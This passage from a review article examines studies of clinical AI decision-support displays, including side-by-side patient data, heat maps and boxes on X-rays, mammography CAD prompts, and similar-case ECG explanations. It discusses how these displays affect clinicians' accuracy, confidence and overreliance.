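One case illustrates the four-step check. The AI box flagged a patient's history of heart-valve disease, a possible reason to limit fluids. But according to the case description, her latest echocardiogram, an ultrasound of the heart, showed no valve disease. Four of the five physicians who saw this conflict looked for further evidence, concluded the disease had resolved, and decided she could tolerate more fluid. The six physicians who saw no AI information for this patient each gave her at most a litre.

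The physicians could settle the conflict because the description included a scan result that the model did not have. The study had no correct answer to compare their decision with, so it is unclear whether giving more fluid, the bolder choice, was also the better one.

A mismatch could also lead a physician to a new explanation for a patient's condition. One physician was surprised to see that similar patients did best when doctors stopped both fluids and vasopressors, and reasoned that propofol, a sedative often given to patients on a ventilator, might be causing the low blood pressure. The physician planned to give some fluid, contrary to the AI information, and to stop treatment if the patient continued to improve.

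But the AI information could also influence physicians without giving them any evidence, even with the patient's data on the screen throughout. In another case, every AI display mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid. Of the 19 physicians who saw a display, 12 considered giving diuretics and nine did. Only one of the six who saw no AI information considered them. Physicians differed in how much they thought the AI had influenced them, so asking them afterwards would not have revealed the pattern.

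The clinicians in both parts of the study saw little use for AI advice on decisions that guidelines already settle, except as confirmation. They were more interested in help with decisions that experts disagree on, such as how much fluid to give or when to withdraw a treatment. For difficult cases, they preferred statistics about real patients to a recommendation alone. Some physicians wanted to see unusual features only after forming their own first impression, which is the order the four-step check requires.

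Sivaraman and colleagues did not measure whether any of this information improved decisions. They suggest that future experiments remove one piece at a time from the same display to find out which pieces help.

### Higher confidence without a clear gain in accuracy

A third study did compare clinicians' judgments with patients' outcomes. Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, tested a system called AICare with 16 participants at hospitals in China. Most were physicians, but there were also two nurses, two medical students and an intern. Those in nephrology estimated whether dialysis patients would die within a year, and those in obstetrics estimated the risk of premature birth in multiple pregnancies.

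AICare plots a patient's risk at each visit as a curve and draws the trends of important laboratory results over it. Pointing at a visit brings up the exact risk and results for that date. Beside the curve, AICare lists the factors that most influenced the prediction and shows a summary written by a large language model. Each participant assessed five patients with AICare and five with a plain, static summary of the same kind of record.

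| Measure | Plain record | AICare | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 (16 participants) | 3.29 | 3.71 | 0.018 |
| Mental workload, from 0 to 100 (16 participants) | 47.5 | 41.6 | 0.023 |
| Accuracy (8 participants) | 62.5% | 72.5% | 0.619 |
| Seconds per case (12 participants) | 113 | 118 | 0.774 |

Participants became more confident, but the gain in accuracy could easily be due to chance. Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy in only eight people, all from one department, so the study can't rule out either a large benefit or some harm. Accuracy rose from 56% to 80% among the five senior clinicians and fell from 73% to 60% among the three juniors, but neither change was statistically significant.

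The model was right about eight of the ten patients, so someone who copied every prediction would have scored 80%. The participants scored lower than that with its help. The researchers deliberately included some wrong predictions, but the published accuracy figures don't separate them from the right ones, so readers can't tell whether participants caught the model's errors. Helping clinicians catch those errors is the main purpose of putting the patient's data beside the output.

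The comparison also can't show how much the placement of the data contributed, because AICare added charts and predictions at the same time. A clear chart of laboratory trends might reduce workload and raise confidence even without a model. A fairer test of placement would give all participants the same prediction and show only half of them the charts beside it.

Screen recordings suggest that experience affects how much clinicians check. Nine senior clinicians inspected points on the curve an average of 2.1 times, compared with 0.6 times for three juniors. The seniors also moved more often between the patient's history and current results. Zhu and colleagues conclude that seniors tested the model's reasoning while juniors used the display to organise their own. That is plausible, but three juniors are too few to establish it, and moving a cursor over a curve doesn't prove that someone is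 checking it.

Interviews give better evidence that showing clinicians the patient's data can expose errors. One chief physician noticed that the written summary listed digestive disease as a risk although the recorded value was zero, meaning the patient did not have it. Another physician, who usually concentrated on albumin and potassium, said the model's emphasis on sodium and parathyroid hormone had broadened her thinking. A third pointed out that the model could not detect changes in a patient's mental state or swelling, which a doctor would notice at the bedside.

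### Choosing a layout

The evidence on layout comes mostly from clinicians' opinions about prototypes, so it is a better guide to what they will tolerate than to what improves their decisions.

If the model's score and the patient's blood pressure are on different screens, the doctor has to remember one while looking at the other. Rahdari and colleagues made 14 visual designs based on their first interviews with clinicians, then reviewed them with five of those clinicians. The clinicians mostly preferred tables, cards and scores that showed every factor at once. They disliked having to zoom or open layers, and one complained of losing "the big picture". They rejected confidence percentages, but they reacted most positively to a design with numerical scores for each treatment option.

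Barda and colleagues (2020) showed nurses and physicians in paediatric intensive care prototype displays that explained a model's estimate of a child's risk of dying in hospital. These clinicians also preferred displays that took less effort to interpret, and what they wanted to know depended on their role and their knowledge of predictive models.

Several AICare users, however, found the risk curve cluttered when it showed many laboratory trends at once. Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend showing the overall trend and the three most important factors first, with the rest available on demand. This conflicts with Rahdari and colleagues' finding that participants disliked layers.

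One compromise is to keep the score, the vital signs, the main laboratory results and any missing values always visible, and to put only the less important details behind a click. The designer should choose the always-visible items with clinicians rather than leave the choice to the model. If the screen shows only the three factors that raised the score most, the doctor will miss the evidence against the score.

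**When the output appears.** A score visible as soon as the chart opens can shape the doctor's view before they have read the data. The display can instead reveal it after the doctor has recorded a first impression. Rahdari and colleagues tried something similar by asking five clinicians to write a case summary and a question, as they would for a specialist, before consulting the chatbot. These clinicians read the answers more critically than the seven who had asked whatever they liked. However, the two groups contained different people, and the longer prompts may also have produced more useful answers.

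**Trends or single values.** A blood pressure of 92/54 is alarming if it was 130/80 an hour ago, but less so if it has been steady for a week. A single value can't show the difference. A trend also helps the doctor spot faulty measurements, since a detached sensor usually produces a sudden jump that no real change in the patient would explain. AICare users rated its risk curve the most useful feature, and one nurse considered it far more valuable than a single score.

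When the score and the measurements share a time axis, the doctor can see whether blood pressure fell before or after the score rose. The right axis depends on the specialty. AICare's designers used calendar dates for dialysis patients but weeks of pregnancy in obstetrics, because an obstetrician interprets the same result differently at 24 and 34 weeks.

Many models can't work with missing values, so developers fill them in. For AICare, they used the patient's last result or, if there was none, the median. If a chart draws these values as an unbroken line, a lactate result from two days ago can look like today's. A designer can avoid this by marking each real measurement with a dot, leaving a gap in the line where a measurement is missing, and labelling any value the software filled in. One obstetrician who used AICare questioned how it handled missing values, which suggests clinicians will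 want this information.

Doctors need to know which data on the screen the model used. If the model has already taken the low blood pressure into account, a doctor who raises the 50% estimate because of it counts the same evidence twice. If the model never received the nurse's note about the sedative, the doctor should adjust the estimate. In the 2023 sepsis study, one clinician assumed that a recommendation was based on the pressure in a large vein near the heart, then found that the explanation listed a blood test of kidney function instead. Trying to guess the basis for the advice took extra mental effort. A small mark beside each input the model used would show this without adding another chart.

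A summary written by a language model can contain statements that the record doesn't support, such as AICare's mention of digestive disease. Zhu and colleagues recommend, but did not test, linking each statement to the data behind it so that a doctor can check it with one click.

A link only helps if the source is accurate. One clinician told Rahdari and colleagues that note-writing software, which listens to consultations, sometimes confused the speakers. For example, it put the doctor's remark about a swollen hand into the history as the patient's complaint. A model that summarised this note would repeat the error, and a link to the note would seem to confirm it. When software has written the note, the link should lead to the transcript or recording if the hospital keeps one.

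Spoken output is the hardest kind to compare with a patient's data. A doctor has to hear it in order and then remember it, instead of glancing back and forth between a written score and a chart. Rahdari and colleagues did not test spoken output, but they discussed voice systems with the clinicians and concluded that speech suits decision support poorly.

### Learning from outcomes over many cases

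Clinicians can also compare a model's outputs with what later happens to their patients. Clinicians interviewed by Tonekaboni and colleagues said this comparison would decide whether they kept using a tool. Experiments by Vinas, Blanco and Matute, published in *PLOS Digital Health* in 2026, cast doubt on how well it works. The 223 physicians in the experiments saw patient recovery data that contradicted an AI system, but mostly failed to learn from it.

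This group is far larger than any in the display studies, and the result suggests that doctors won't necessarily correct a model just because the evidence is in front of them. But learning from a series of outcomes is a different task from checking one output against one patient's chart.

Suppose an AI system recommends a drug. Of the 20 patients who take it, 14 recover, as do 7 of the 10 who don't. The recovery rate is 70% in both groups, so there is no evidence here that the drug works. A physician can't see this from any single patient and has to track both groups and compare their rates, while 14 recoveries after following the advice can easily feel like success. By contrast, a physician can recognise a detached sensor from one patient's record, without remembering any earlier cases.

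Physicians could therefore be good at spotting a faulty reading even if they learn poorly from outcomes. In the sepsis and AICare studies, several people noticed a specific conflict between the output and the record, but none of these studies measured how many conflicts people missed.

The two tasks are more alike when the patient's data are ambiguous. A slightly raised heart rate could be a sign of sepsis, pain or anxiety, and a doctor who has just read "50% risk of sepsis" may settle on sepsis. In both tasks, the doctor has to weigh the evidence heavily enough to overrule the AI output they have already seen. The results of Vinas and colleagues are therefore most relevant to borderline cases, where doctors also need the most help.

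They also suggest that hospitals shouldn't leave clinicians to work out a model's reliability from experience. A hospital can record the outcomes and display the model's local accuracy. Doctors wouldn't have to keep count themselves, but they would still have to believe the figure when it contradicts the model.

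## Marking the image or record with the model's findings

Even with the patient's data beside the output, a clinician may not know which part of the data the output depends on. An annotation, a mark or note that the model or a person places on the data, can show this. If a model flags pneumonia on a chest X-ray, a box around a patch of the left lung shows the radiologist where to look. On the sepsis screen, a highlight on the falling blood pressure would do the same.

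Clinicians can easily read too much into a mark, which shows where a finding is or what influenced the model's output, but not how likely the output is to be correct.

| Mark | What it shows | What a clinician might wrongly infer |
|---|---|---|
| Box or arrow | Roughly where the model found something | The rest of the image is normal |
| Outline | Where the model drew the edge of the finding | The disease stops at the line |
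| Heat map | Which pixels influenced the output most | Red areas are probably diseased |
| Highlighted entry in a record | Which values influenced the estimate most | Those values are the cause of the illness |

### How a heat map gets its colours

Ihongbe, Fouad and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging*, compared two common ways of showing what influenced a neural network. One of them, Grad-CAM, uses the network's last image-processing layer, which holds a stack of coarse grids. Each grid records where a certain visual pattern appears in the image. The heat map for a diagnosis is a weighted sum of these grids:

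map = α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + α₃A₃ + …

Here A₁ is the first grid, and α₁ measures how much the diagnosis score would rise if that pattern were stronger. The software then stretches the map over the original image and colours it.

The stretching blurs the map. MobileNetV2, one of the networks in the study, normally reduces an image 224 pixels wide to a seven-by-seven grid. On an X-ray of an adult chest 35 cm across, each cell would be about 5 cm wide. Such a map can mark a region of the lung but can't show the outline of a small nodule.

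The colours are also relative, because software usually rescales each map to make its highest value red. A near-certain output and a near-guess can therefore both produce a bright red spot. Some products instead use colour to show probability. AuntMinnie's *AI improves lung cancer detection on chest radiographs* shows a map on which a change from blue to red means that a nodule is more likely. That map is an explicit confidence label as well as a mark. A radiologist who uses both kinds of software needs a legend to tell them apart.

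The other method, LIME, divides the image into patches and alters them in many combinations. It records how the output changes, fits a simple model to estimate each patch's influence, and greys out the patches that matter least.

### When the mark is in the wrong place

Marks can help a clinician judge an output. If the box for "pneumonia" surrounds a pacemaker or a fold of skin, the radiologist has a reason to reject the finding. A box around normal-looking lung is also a reason to reject it, but the radiologist has to consider whether the model detected something too faint to notice.

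A misplaced mark is weak evidence of an error if correct outputs often have one too, and the same is true of a mismatch between an output and the patient's data. Suppose a model reports pneumonia on 100 X-rays and is right about 80 of them. The table compares two hypothetical kinds of mark, one of which rarely falls outside the lungs when the model is right.

| | Box | Heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Mark outside the lungs, model right | 2 of 80 | 24 of 80 |
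| Mark outside the lungs, model wrong | 8 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Chance that the output is right if the mark is outside the lungs | 2 of 10 (20%) | 24 of 32 (75%) |
| Chance that the output is right if the mark is inside the lungs | 78 of 90 (87%) | 56 of 68 (82%) |

A radiologist has good reason to doubt an output whose box lies outside the lungs. A stray heat map, however, barely changes the odds that the output is wrong, and someone who rejected every output with one would discard 24 correct findings to avoid eight errors. Before relying on marks as a cue, a developer should therefore compare where they fell in past cases the model got right with where they fell in cases it got wrong.

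The same problem affects marks on a record. Two methods can attribute the same prediction to different values, which researchers call the disagreement problem. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, 2026) reports 2024 interviews about this problem with seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care. The interviews used a prototype that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, when a patient's vital signs will trigger a hospital's early warning system.

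For each of two patients, the prototype gave two lists of the three main factors behind the prediction, each produced by a different method. For one patient, the top factor in one list was the vital sign that later set off the alarm, but the other list left it out. For the other patient, both lists included the sign that set off the alarm but ranked it differently.

The disagreements did not trouble the clinicians much as long as the prediction was accurate. Six said they would prioritize accurate predictions over accurate explanations. One senior nurse would take any alert seriously and examine the patient even if the explanation was poor. Three clinicians pointed out that different explanations could lead to the same decision, which is more true of an alert meant only to bring someone to the bedside than of a list meant to help choose a treatment. Three also warned that ambiguous factors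 could be confusing, and a senior doctor said that information out of context might make him less certain.

Clinicians at the bedside, however, don't yet know whether a prediction is accurate. Every prediction in the scenarios was correct, so the interviews can't show whether clinicians would use a strange explanation to catch a wrong prediction. The scenarios show that a correct alert can come with an explanation that leaves out the main sign, so a strange explanation is weak evidence that an alert is wrong.

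A plausible list may be the greater danger. Twelve of the 14 said they trusted a tool more when it matched their own thinking. A doctor who already suspects sepsis will find a highlighted drop in blood pressure convincing, even if a sedative caused it.

### Choosing the shape and strength of a mark

In *A User Interface to Communicate Interpretable AI Decisions to Radiologists*, Ou, Barnett and colleagues tried three kinds of mark on mammograms (breast X-rays). Their model assesses the edge of a breast mass, because a ragged edge is more often a sign of cancer than a smooth one. It compares parts of the mass with parts of its training images.

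Full heat maps contained too much for a radiologist to take in quickly, and boxes covered so much of the mass that they didn't show which part of the edge mattered. The developers settled on a semi-transparent overlay that highlights the 5% of pixels with the highest heat map values.

An overlay like this is easier to read, but it always covers 5% of the image, so its area doesn't indicate the size of the abnormality or the strength of the evidence. A fixed cut-off on the underlying values would leave some images with no overlay, which might be more informative.

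The interface also shows how closely each part of the mass resembles its match in the training data. The model produces this as a decimal with no natural scale, so the developers replaced it with the categories high, medium and low similarity. "High" is easier to understand than a figure such as 6.83, but it loses detail, since two nearly equal scores can fall on either side of a cut-off. The developers don't report where the cut-offs are or whether the model is right more often when similarity is high. Without that information, a radiologist could easily mistake "high similarity" for "high confidence", particularly as the same panel shows the model's confidence.

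The categories did at least let readers notice when something was wrong. In a trial on 75 patients, readers found cases that looked very similar to the new case but had a low similarity rating. They also noticed that the model sometimes highlighted a whole mass instead of only its edge, as it should have. These signs of a faulty model are useful, but a reader who sees them still has to decide whether to doubt the diagnosis or only the explanation.

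The trial had just three readers, all co-authors: a radiologist, a professor of medical physics and a graduate student in computer science. With the model's help, the student's estimates of malignancy improved whether or not the model was right, and the physicist's estimates got worse when it was wrong. The radiologist's estimates didn't change. Ou and colleagues rightly draw no general conclusion from these results.

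In a 2023 survey, Ihongbe and colleagues showed heat maps on chest X-rays and CT scans to 26 clinicians, eight of them radiologists. Thirteen said the colours made the scans harder to read, and only three disagreed. The main concern was colour blindness. Even so, 19 of the 26 preferred the heat maps to LIME's greyed-out images, perhaps because greying out hides parts of the scan that a radiologist may want to check.

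A faint overlay or thin outline leaves more of the tissue visible, and a single key that hides every mark lets the radiologist see the untouched image. Ou and colleagues provided two buttons, one that opens the explanation with the coloured overlay and one that opens it without. Half of the clinicians Rahman and colleagues interviewed wanted explanations to be simple, concise and optional.

### Correct advice with and without arrows

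The largest of the experiments on marks tested arrows on chest X-rays. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) recruited 223 physicians in the United States and Canada for *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*. Of these, 106 were radiologists and 117 worked in internal or emergency medicine, where doctors often read X-rays without specialist training.

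Each physician reviewed eight cases online, each with a short history, an X-ray, written findings and a suggested diagnosis. Half of the cases, chosen at random, also had arrows pointing to the area the diagnosis was based on. The researchers left two cases out of the analysis, one because the X-ray was normal and had nothing to mark, and the other because of a technical fault.

With arrows, non-radiologists' accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points (p = 0.042). Radiologists' accuracy rose by 3.4 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.12). The radiologists did well even without arrows, so they had little room to improve, but the arrows seemed to help them on the hardest case. The published analysis doesn't test whether the two gains differ, so it doesn't show that marks help only non-specialists.

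More importantly, these gains may not reflect better judgment, because all the advice was correct and the researchers counted an answer as accurate if the physician agreed with it. A physician who accepted every suggestion without opening an X-ray would have scored 100%. The arrows therefore reduced underreliance, but the experiment can't show whether they would also have increased overreliance. Gaube and colleagues suspect that their participants would have followed wrong advice as well, because physicians in their previous study, which used the same cases, often did.

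The arrows had little effect on physicians' confidence in their diagnoses, even among the non-radiologists, who agreed with the advice more often when it included arrows.

The experiment also tested whether the stated source of the advice affected physicians' agreement with it. A radiologist had prepared all of the advice, but half of the physicians read that it came from an experienced radiologist and half that it came from an AI system. Agreement was 4.2 points higher with the AI label among non-radiologists and 3.2 points higher among radiologists, but neither difference was statistically significant. The results offer little evidence that physicians discount a mark because it is attributed to a machine.

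A screen should distinguish a model's marks from a radiologist's. A radiologist's arrow usually means that someone has looked at the whole image and made a judgment, whereas a model's arrow may mean only that a score passed a threshold. If both look the same, a later reader may think a colleague has confirmed a finding that nobody has checked.

Newer work on patient records has also not separated the effect of the explanation from that of the advice. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* (2026), 20 physicians assessed real lung cancer cases, first alone and then with a model's predictions and the factors behind them. Their accuracy in judging whether the disease would be controlled rose from 57% to 65%. They recognised more of the patients whose disease was controlled (87%, up from 72%) but slightly fewer of those whose disease was not. Because the physicians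 saw the predictions and factors together, it is unclear how much of the improvement, if any, came from the factors.

### Wrong advice with and without a box

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) did include wrong advice in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*. Between 2020 and 2022, six radiologists at one US institution read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The researchers analysed only five of the radiologists because the sixth had partly guessed the purpose of the study.

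The first session had no AI. In the other three, each image was labeled "normal" or "abnormal", supposedly by an AI program. The researchers had chosen the labels themselves and made 12 of them wrong. They told the radiologists that the AI result would be deleted in one session and kept on file in the other two. In the last session, every "abnormal" image also had a box around the suspicious area. The table gives the error rates for the 12 images with wrong labels.

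| Session | Missed cancers: AI wrongly said "normal" (4 images) | Unnecessary follow-up: AI wrongly said "abnormal" (8 images) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Result kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Result kept, box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Wrong labels did a lot of harm in every session, though the box appears to have reduced it. Bernstein and colleagues conclude that a box makes radiologists less vulnerable to incorrect AI. The detailed results give less support to the idea that radiologists used the box to check the AI's output.

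If they had, the benefit should have appeared on images that the AI wrongly classified as abnormal, because those images had a box on healthy tissue for the radiologist to reject. Unnecessary follow-up was only 5.5 points lower with the box, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.19). The significant improvement was in missed cancers (p = 0.04), on images that the AI had classified as normal, which therefore had no box.

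Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes saved effort on the abnormal images, which left the radiologists with more attention for the rest. That is possible, but the session with boxes always came last, after the radiologists had read the same X-rays three times, so practice could explain the improvement just as well. The sample is also very small. Five radiologists reading four images gives 20 readings per session, so the drop from 33.0% to 20.7% amounts to two or three readings.

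When the AI was right, radiologists sent more cancer patients for follow-up with the box than without it (p < 0.001). This fits the results for Gaube's arrows. Both experiments show that marks help physicians accept correct findings, but neither shows that they help physicians reject wrong ones. In both, people rather than a model produced the advice and the marks, so neither tested the strange positions that a real model sometimes highlights.

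Keeping the result on file had a smaller effect. The rate of unnecessary follow-up was 5.5 points higher when radiologists believed that the hospital would keep the result (p = 0.03), and the rate of missed cancers was 6.3 points higher, which was not significant (p = 0.13). A radiologist may hesitate to contradict a machine if a lawyer could later find the disagreement. This pressure is probably stronger in practice than in an experiment without legal consequences. A hospital that deleted the results could not calculate the algorithm's local accuracy, so it might instead keep them in a quality log outside the patient's file, though this experiment did not test that arrangement.

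### Attention to the rest of the image

Critics worry mainly that marks draw attention away from unmarked areas and make a wrong output look justified. Some of the clinicians Ihongbe and colleagues surveyed shared these concerns, complaining of "cognitive bias" and of losing focus on the original image.

Much of the evidence comes from mammography, where radiologists have used computer-aided detection (CAD) for decades. CAD software marks areas that might be cancer. Bernstein and colleagues cite a 2004 experiment by Alberdi and others on cancers that the software had failed to mark. Readers without CAD recognised 46% of them, while readers with CAD recognised only 21%. The two groups contained different people, but a gap that large suggests that readers treated the absence of a mark as reassurance.

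Prompts on healthy tissue cause the opposite error. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (2003) tested 19 radiologists on 120 sets of mammograms that had originally been read as negative. Thirty-one of the women developed cancer before their next screening. The software made 340 marks, an average of 2.8 per woman, and marked the mammograms of 73 of the 89 women who did not have cancer. Only 18 of its marks, about one in 20, matched an abnormality that reviewers could see at the site of a cancer.

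| | Without CAD | With CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that identified the cancer | 190 of 589 (32%) | 248 of 589 (42%) |
| Healthy women recalled for more tests | 287 of 1,691 readings (17%) | 405 of 1,691 readings (24%) |

The prompts clearly helped radiologists find cancers, which is the best argument against the critics. But the trade-off looks worse when cancer is rare. If 50 of 10,000 women had cancers this hard to see, the same changes in detection and recall rates would mean about five more cancers found and nearly 700 more healthy women recalled.

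The size of a prompt may also affect readers' decisions. According to *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* (2008), readers were more likely to recall healthy women whose mammograms had larger prompts. This doesn't prove that prompt size caused the recalls, because the tissue under larger prompts may have looked more suspicious.

*Clinically missed cancer* (Nishikawa, Schmidt and Linver, 2012) found that CAD helped radiologists make fewer errors, although they ignored more than two-thirds of its prompts. When software marks nearly every patient, ignoring most prompts is sensible, but the habit can also lead a radiologist to dismiss a prompt that marks a real cancer. Current models may produce far fewer false marks than older ones. That would make each mark more informative, but it could also make an unmarked cancer easier to miss, because radiologists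 would have more reason to trust an unmarked image.

### Showing marks only on request

Hiding the software's marks until radiologists ask for them is one way to protect their own search. Samulski, Hupse and colleagues (2010) built a workstation that does this, described in *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support*. Radiologists select an area they are unsure about, and if the software has found something there, its mark appears with a rating of how likely the finding is to be malignant.

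*Computer-aided Detection of Masses at Mammography* (Hupse, Samulski and colleagues, 2013) compared this design with ordinary prompts. Nine screening radiologists and three residents read 200 mammograms twice, once with each design. Of these mammograms, 63 had a mass that screening had found, 17 had a cancer that it had missed, 20 had caused false alarms, and 100 were normal. In the session with prompts, readers recorded their findings before and after the prompts appeared.

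The researchers measured how well readers located cancers while keeping false alarms below 20%, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Readers scored 0.57 without help and 0.62 with marks on request (p = 0.009). Ordinary prompts did not change the score.

This result suggests that many errors in reading mammograms are errors of judgment. Marks on request appear only for areas the reader selects, so they must have helped with areas that readers had already noticed but might have misjudged. The result also means that showing all the marks after a first unaided reading isn't enough by itself, since the ordinary prompts in this experiment worked that way.

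The timing of the marks may not explain all of the benefit. Selecting an area also brought up the software's suspiciousness score, an explicit confidence label. In a passage quoted by Health Imaging, Hupse and colleagues attribute the potential benefit to marks that readers can query and that come with a score. Separating the effects of timing and score would require an experiment that offers marks on request both with and without scores.

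Hiding marks also has a drawback, as a case in AuntMinnie's article illustrates. A radiologist misread the chest X-ray of a 71-year-old man. In a second session, this time with the colour map, the radiologist marked a cancer in an area that overlapped the diaphragm, and a CT scan showed a mass 6.8 cm across. If the map had appeared only on request, the radiologist would have had to suspect that area first.

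A designer could keep most marks hidden and, once the radiologist has finished, reveal any strong finding in an area they didn't select. Radiologists would still search unaided, and the late marks would catch some oversights. This would work only if the late marks were rare and usually right. Otherwise, radiologists would soon learn to dismiss them, as they did with most CAD prompts.

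## Showing similar past cases and letting clinicians change the inputs

A heat map can show a cardiologist which part of a heartbeat influenced a model, but not what mattered about that part, such as its height or width. Similar past cases can help. If the software labels a heartbeat abnormal and displays the training beats it treats as most similar, the cardiologist can check whether the beats share a feature that clinicians would also consider abnormal.

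### How the software finds similar cases

*Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs*, the 2021 study behind the heartbeat classifier discussed earlier, built such a display. It works in four steps:

1. The network processes every training beat, and its last hidden layer turns each one into a list of 32 numbers. These numbers capture features that the network learned to use in telling the four classes apart.
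2. The software stores the lists for all 81,123 training beats.
3. When a new beat arrives, the software calculates the distance between its list (a) and each stored list (b):

distance = √((a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (a₃₂ − b₃₂)²)

4. The screen shows the 50 beats with the smallest distances, known as the nearest neighbours, with their known labels.

A bar chart shows how many neighbours are in each class, and a row of coloured dots shows the neighbours in order from most to least similar. The user can select any stretch of dots to see the original signals overlaid. The plot looks almost like a single line if the beats are alike and like a tangle if they differ.

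Suppose the display shows only ten neighbours, seven supraventricular and three normal. The software could summarise this as "70% supraventricular". That figure is the share of neighbours with that label, which differs from local accuracy, the share the model classified correctly. How the beats look affects what the 70% means for this patient. The P wave, mentioned in the table's second row, is a small bump that the heart's upper chambers produce before the main spike.

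| What the cardiologist sees | What it suggests | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The three normal beats look just like the patient's beat | Beats of either class can have this shape | Examine the beats before and after it |
| The three normal beats have a P wave, but the patient's beat and the other seven do not | The normal beats are a poor match | Give "supraventricular" more weight than 70% |
| The three normal beats match the patient's beat better than the other seven do | The minority label is probably right | Consider overriding the model |
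| None of the ten looks like the patient's beat | The model has no good comparison | Give its answer little weight |

A label that gave only the percentage would be the same in all four situations.

### Agreement with right and wrong predictions

The researchers tested the display with 11 physicians and three final-year medical students, who thought aloud as they classified heartbeats. Each person classified 12 beats with each of three displays, and the model misclassified four of each 12. One display gave the predicted class and its probability, and highlighted the parts of the beat that LIME rated most important. Another showed the nearest neighbours. The third, which always came last, added an editor for changing the beat. The table shows how often participants agreed with the model.

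| | Highlights and probability | Neighbours | Neighbours and editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 64% | 70% | 67% |
| Model wrong | 73% | 48% | 50% |

With highlights, participants agreed with wrong predictions more often than with right ones. Neighbours reversed this, reducing overreliance without increasing underreliance.

The experiment was small, however. Each figure for wrong predictions comes from 56 judgments, participants varied widely, and the researchers reported no significance test. They also counted "not sure" as not agreeing. Participants who doubted a wrong prediction often asked for more information about the patient instead of rejecting the prediction, which is sensible on a ward but doesn't mean they found the right answer.

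The participants' comments help explain the difference. When shown the highlights, seven of the 14 leaned towards the correct class and then convinced themselves it was wrong. One thought a beat looked abnormal, noticed that the model had classified it as normal, and found reasons to agree, such as a small main spike. Highlights make this easy because they show doctors where to look but not why, so doctors have to supply the reason themselves.

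Participants could test their reasoning against the neighbours. In one case, the model classified a beat as normal because most of its neighbours were normal. A physician noticed that the normal neighbours had a P wave, while the patient's beat and its supraventricular neighbours did not, and correctly chose supraventricular. Eight participants compared neighbours from different classes in this way.

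### Ambiguous beats and badly learned classes

Mixed labels among the neighbours can mean that the beat is ambiguous or that the model has learned a class badly. Participants could often recognise ambiguity. One saw ventricular beats among the neighbours of a fusion beat and thought this reasonable because a fusion beat is partly ventricular. Another could not decide between two classes, found it reassuring that the model's output was split between the same two, and planned further tests.

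When the neighbours' signals formed a tangle, all 14 participants gave the prediction less weight. The matches were poor because supraventricular beats were rare in the training data, so the network had learned that class imprecisely and had few close examples to retrieve. But participants didn't realise this until the researchers explained it after the session. A designer could show it by printing the number of training beats beside each class, roughly 2,200 for supraventricular beats and 72,000 for normal ones.

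### Changing the input to test the model

The editor lets a doctor stretch, compress, amplify or dampen a beat, or one part of it, and see how the neighbours change. The researchers chose these changes with a cardiologist so that doctors could test features they already use to read an ECG.

A doctor can check whether an answer is fragile by changing the input in a way that has no clinical meaning. If stretching a beat slightly turns "supraventricular" into "normal", the first answer depended on a trivial detail and deserves little weight. Six participants tried small changes. One of them saw the answer switch quickly between those two classes and became less sure that the model could tell them apart.

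The same test would work on the sepsis screen. Raising the systolic blood pressure from 92 to 93 should barely change a 50% risk, so a fall to 20% would be a reason to doubt the model. The doctor should watch the risk rather than the alert, because even a sound model's alert can switch off when a score just above the threshold drops slightly. The software would also have to keep the edited values out of the patient's record.

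Passing this test proves much less than failing it, because a program that called every beat normal would never change its answer and so would always pass. Failing can also be misleading if the edit creates a beat that no heart would produce.

Ten participants instead used the editor to make a change they expected to matter. One physician was unsure about a nearly normal beat that the model classified as ventricular, and guessed that the model was responding to the beat's narrowness. When the physician stretched the beat, the neighbours moved towards normal, as predicted, and the physician became more confident that the beat was ventricular. However, another participant gave the usual rule that a ventricular beat has a *broad* main spike. The test may therefore have confirmed the physician's mistaken idea because the model made the same mistake.

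Participants agreed with wrong predictions about as often with the editor as without it, so there is no sign that the editor reduced overreliance further. Five participants could not understand some of the changes they saw, and the students often didn't know what to test. Participants also tended not to use the editor when the neighbours were consistent, so they probably would not have used it to catch an error on which all the neighbours agreed.

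### Reference images for a proposed diagnosis

Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) tested a simpler display in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*. It shows the AI's diagnosis beside four X-rays that physicians have confirmed as examples of that diagnosis. The software retrieves the examples, and the physician judges whether the patient's X-ray resembles them. Because all four share the AI's diagnosis, the physician sees no competing diagnosis and cannot tell how much diagnoses vary among the past X-rays most similar to the patient's.

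The study included 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists. Each diagnosed 12 chest X-rays showing a mass or nodule, an enlarged heart, air around a lung or fluid around a lung. They saw three X-rays with each of four displays, and the AI was right about eight of the 12. The table shows the physicians' accuracy.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% |
| AI diagnosis | 64% | 27% |
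| AI diagnosis with optional heat map | 65% | 25% |
| AI diagnosis with four reference images | 69% | 27% |

Solomon and colleagues describe the accuracy with reference images as 70% overall, but that figure covers only the X-rays on which the AI was right. Across all the X-rays, it was about 55%:

(2/3 × 69) + (1/3 × 27) = 55

The same calculation gives 52% for the AI diagnosis alone and 38% for no AI. Someone who copied every AI diagnosis would have scored 67%. The advantage of reference images over the diagnosis alone is also uncertain, since the 95% interval around the 69% runs from 57% to 81%.

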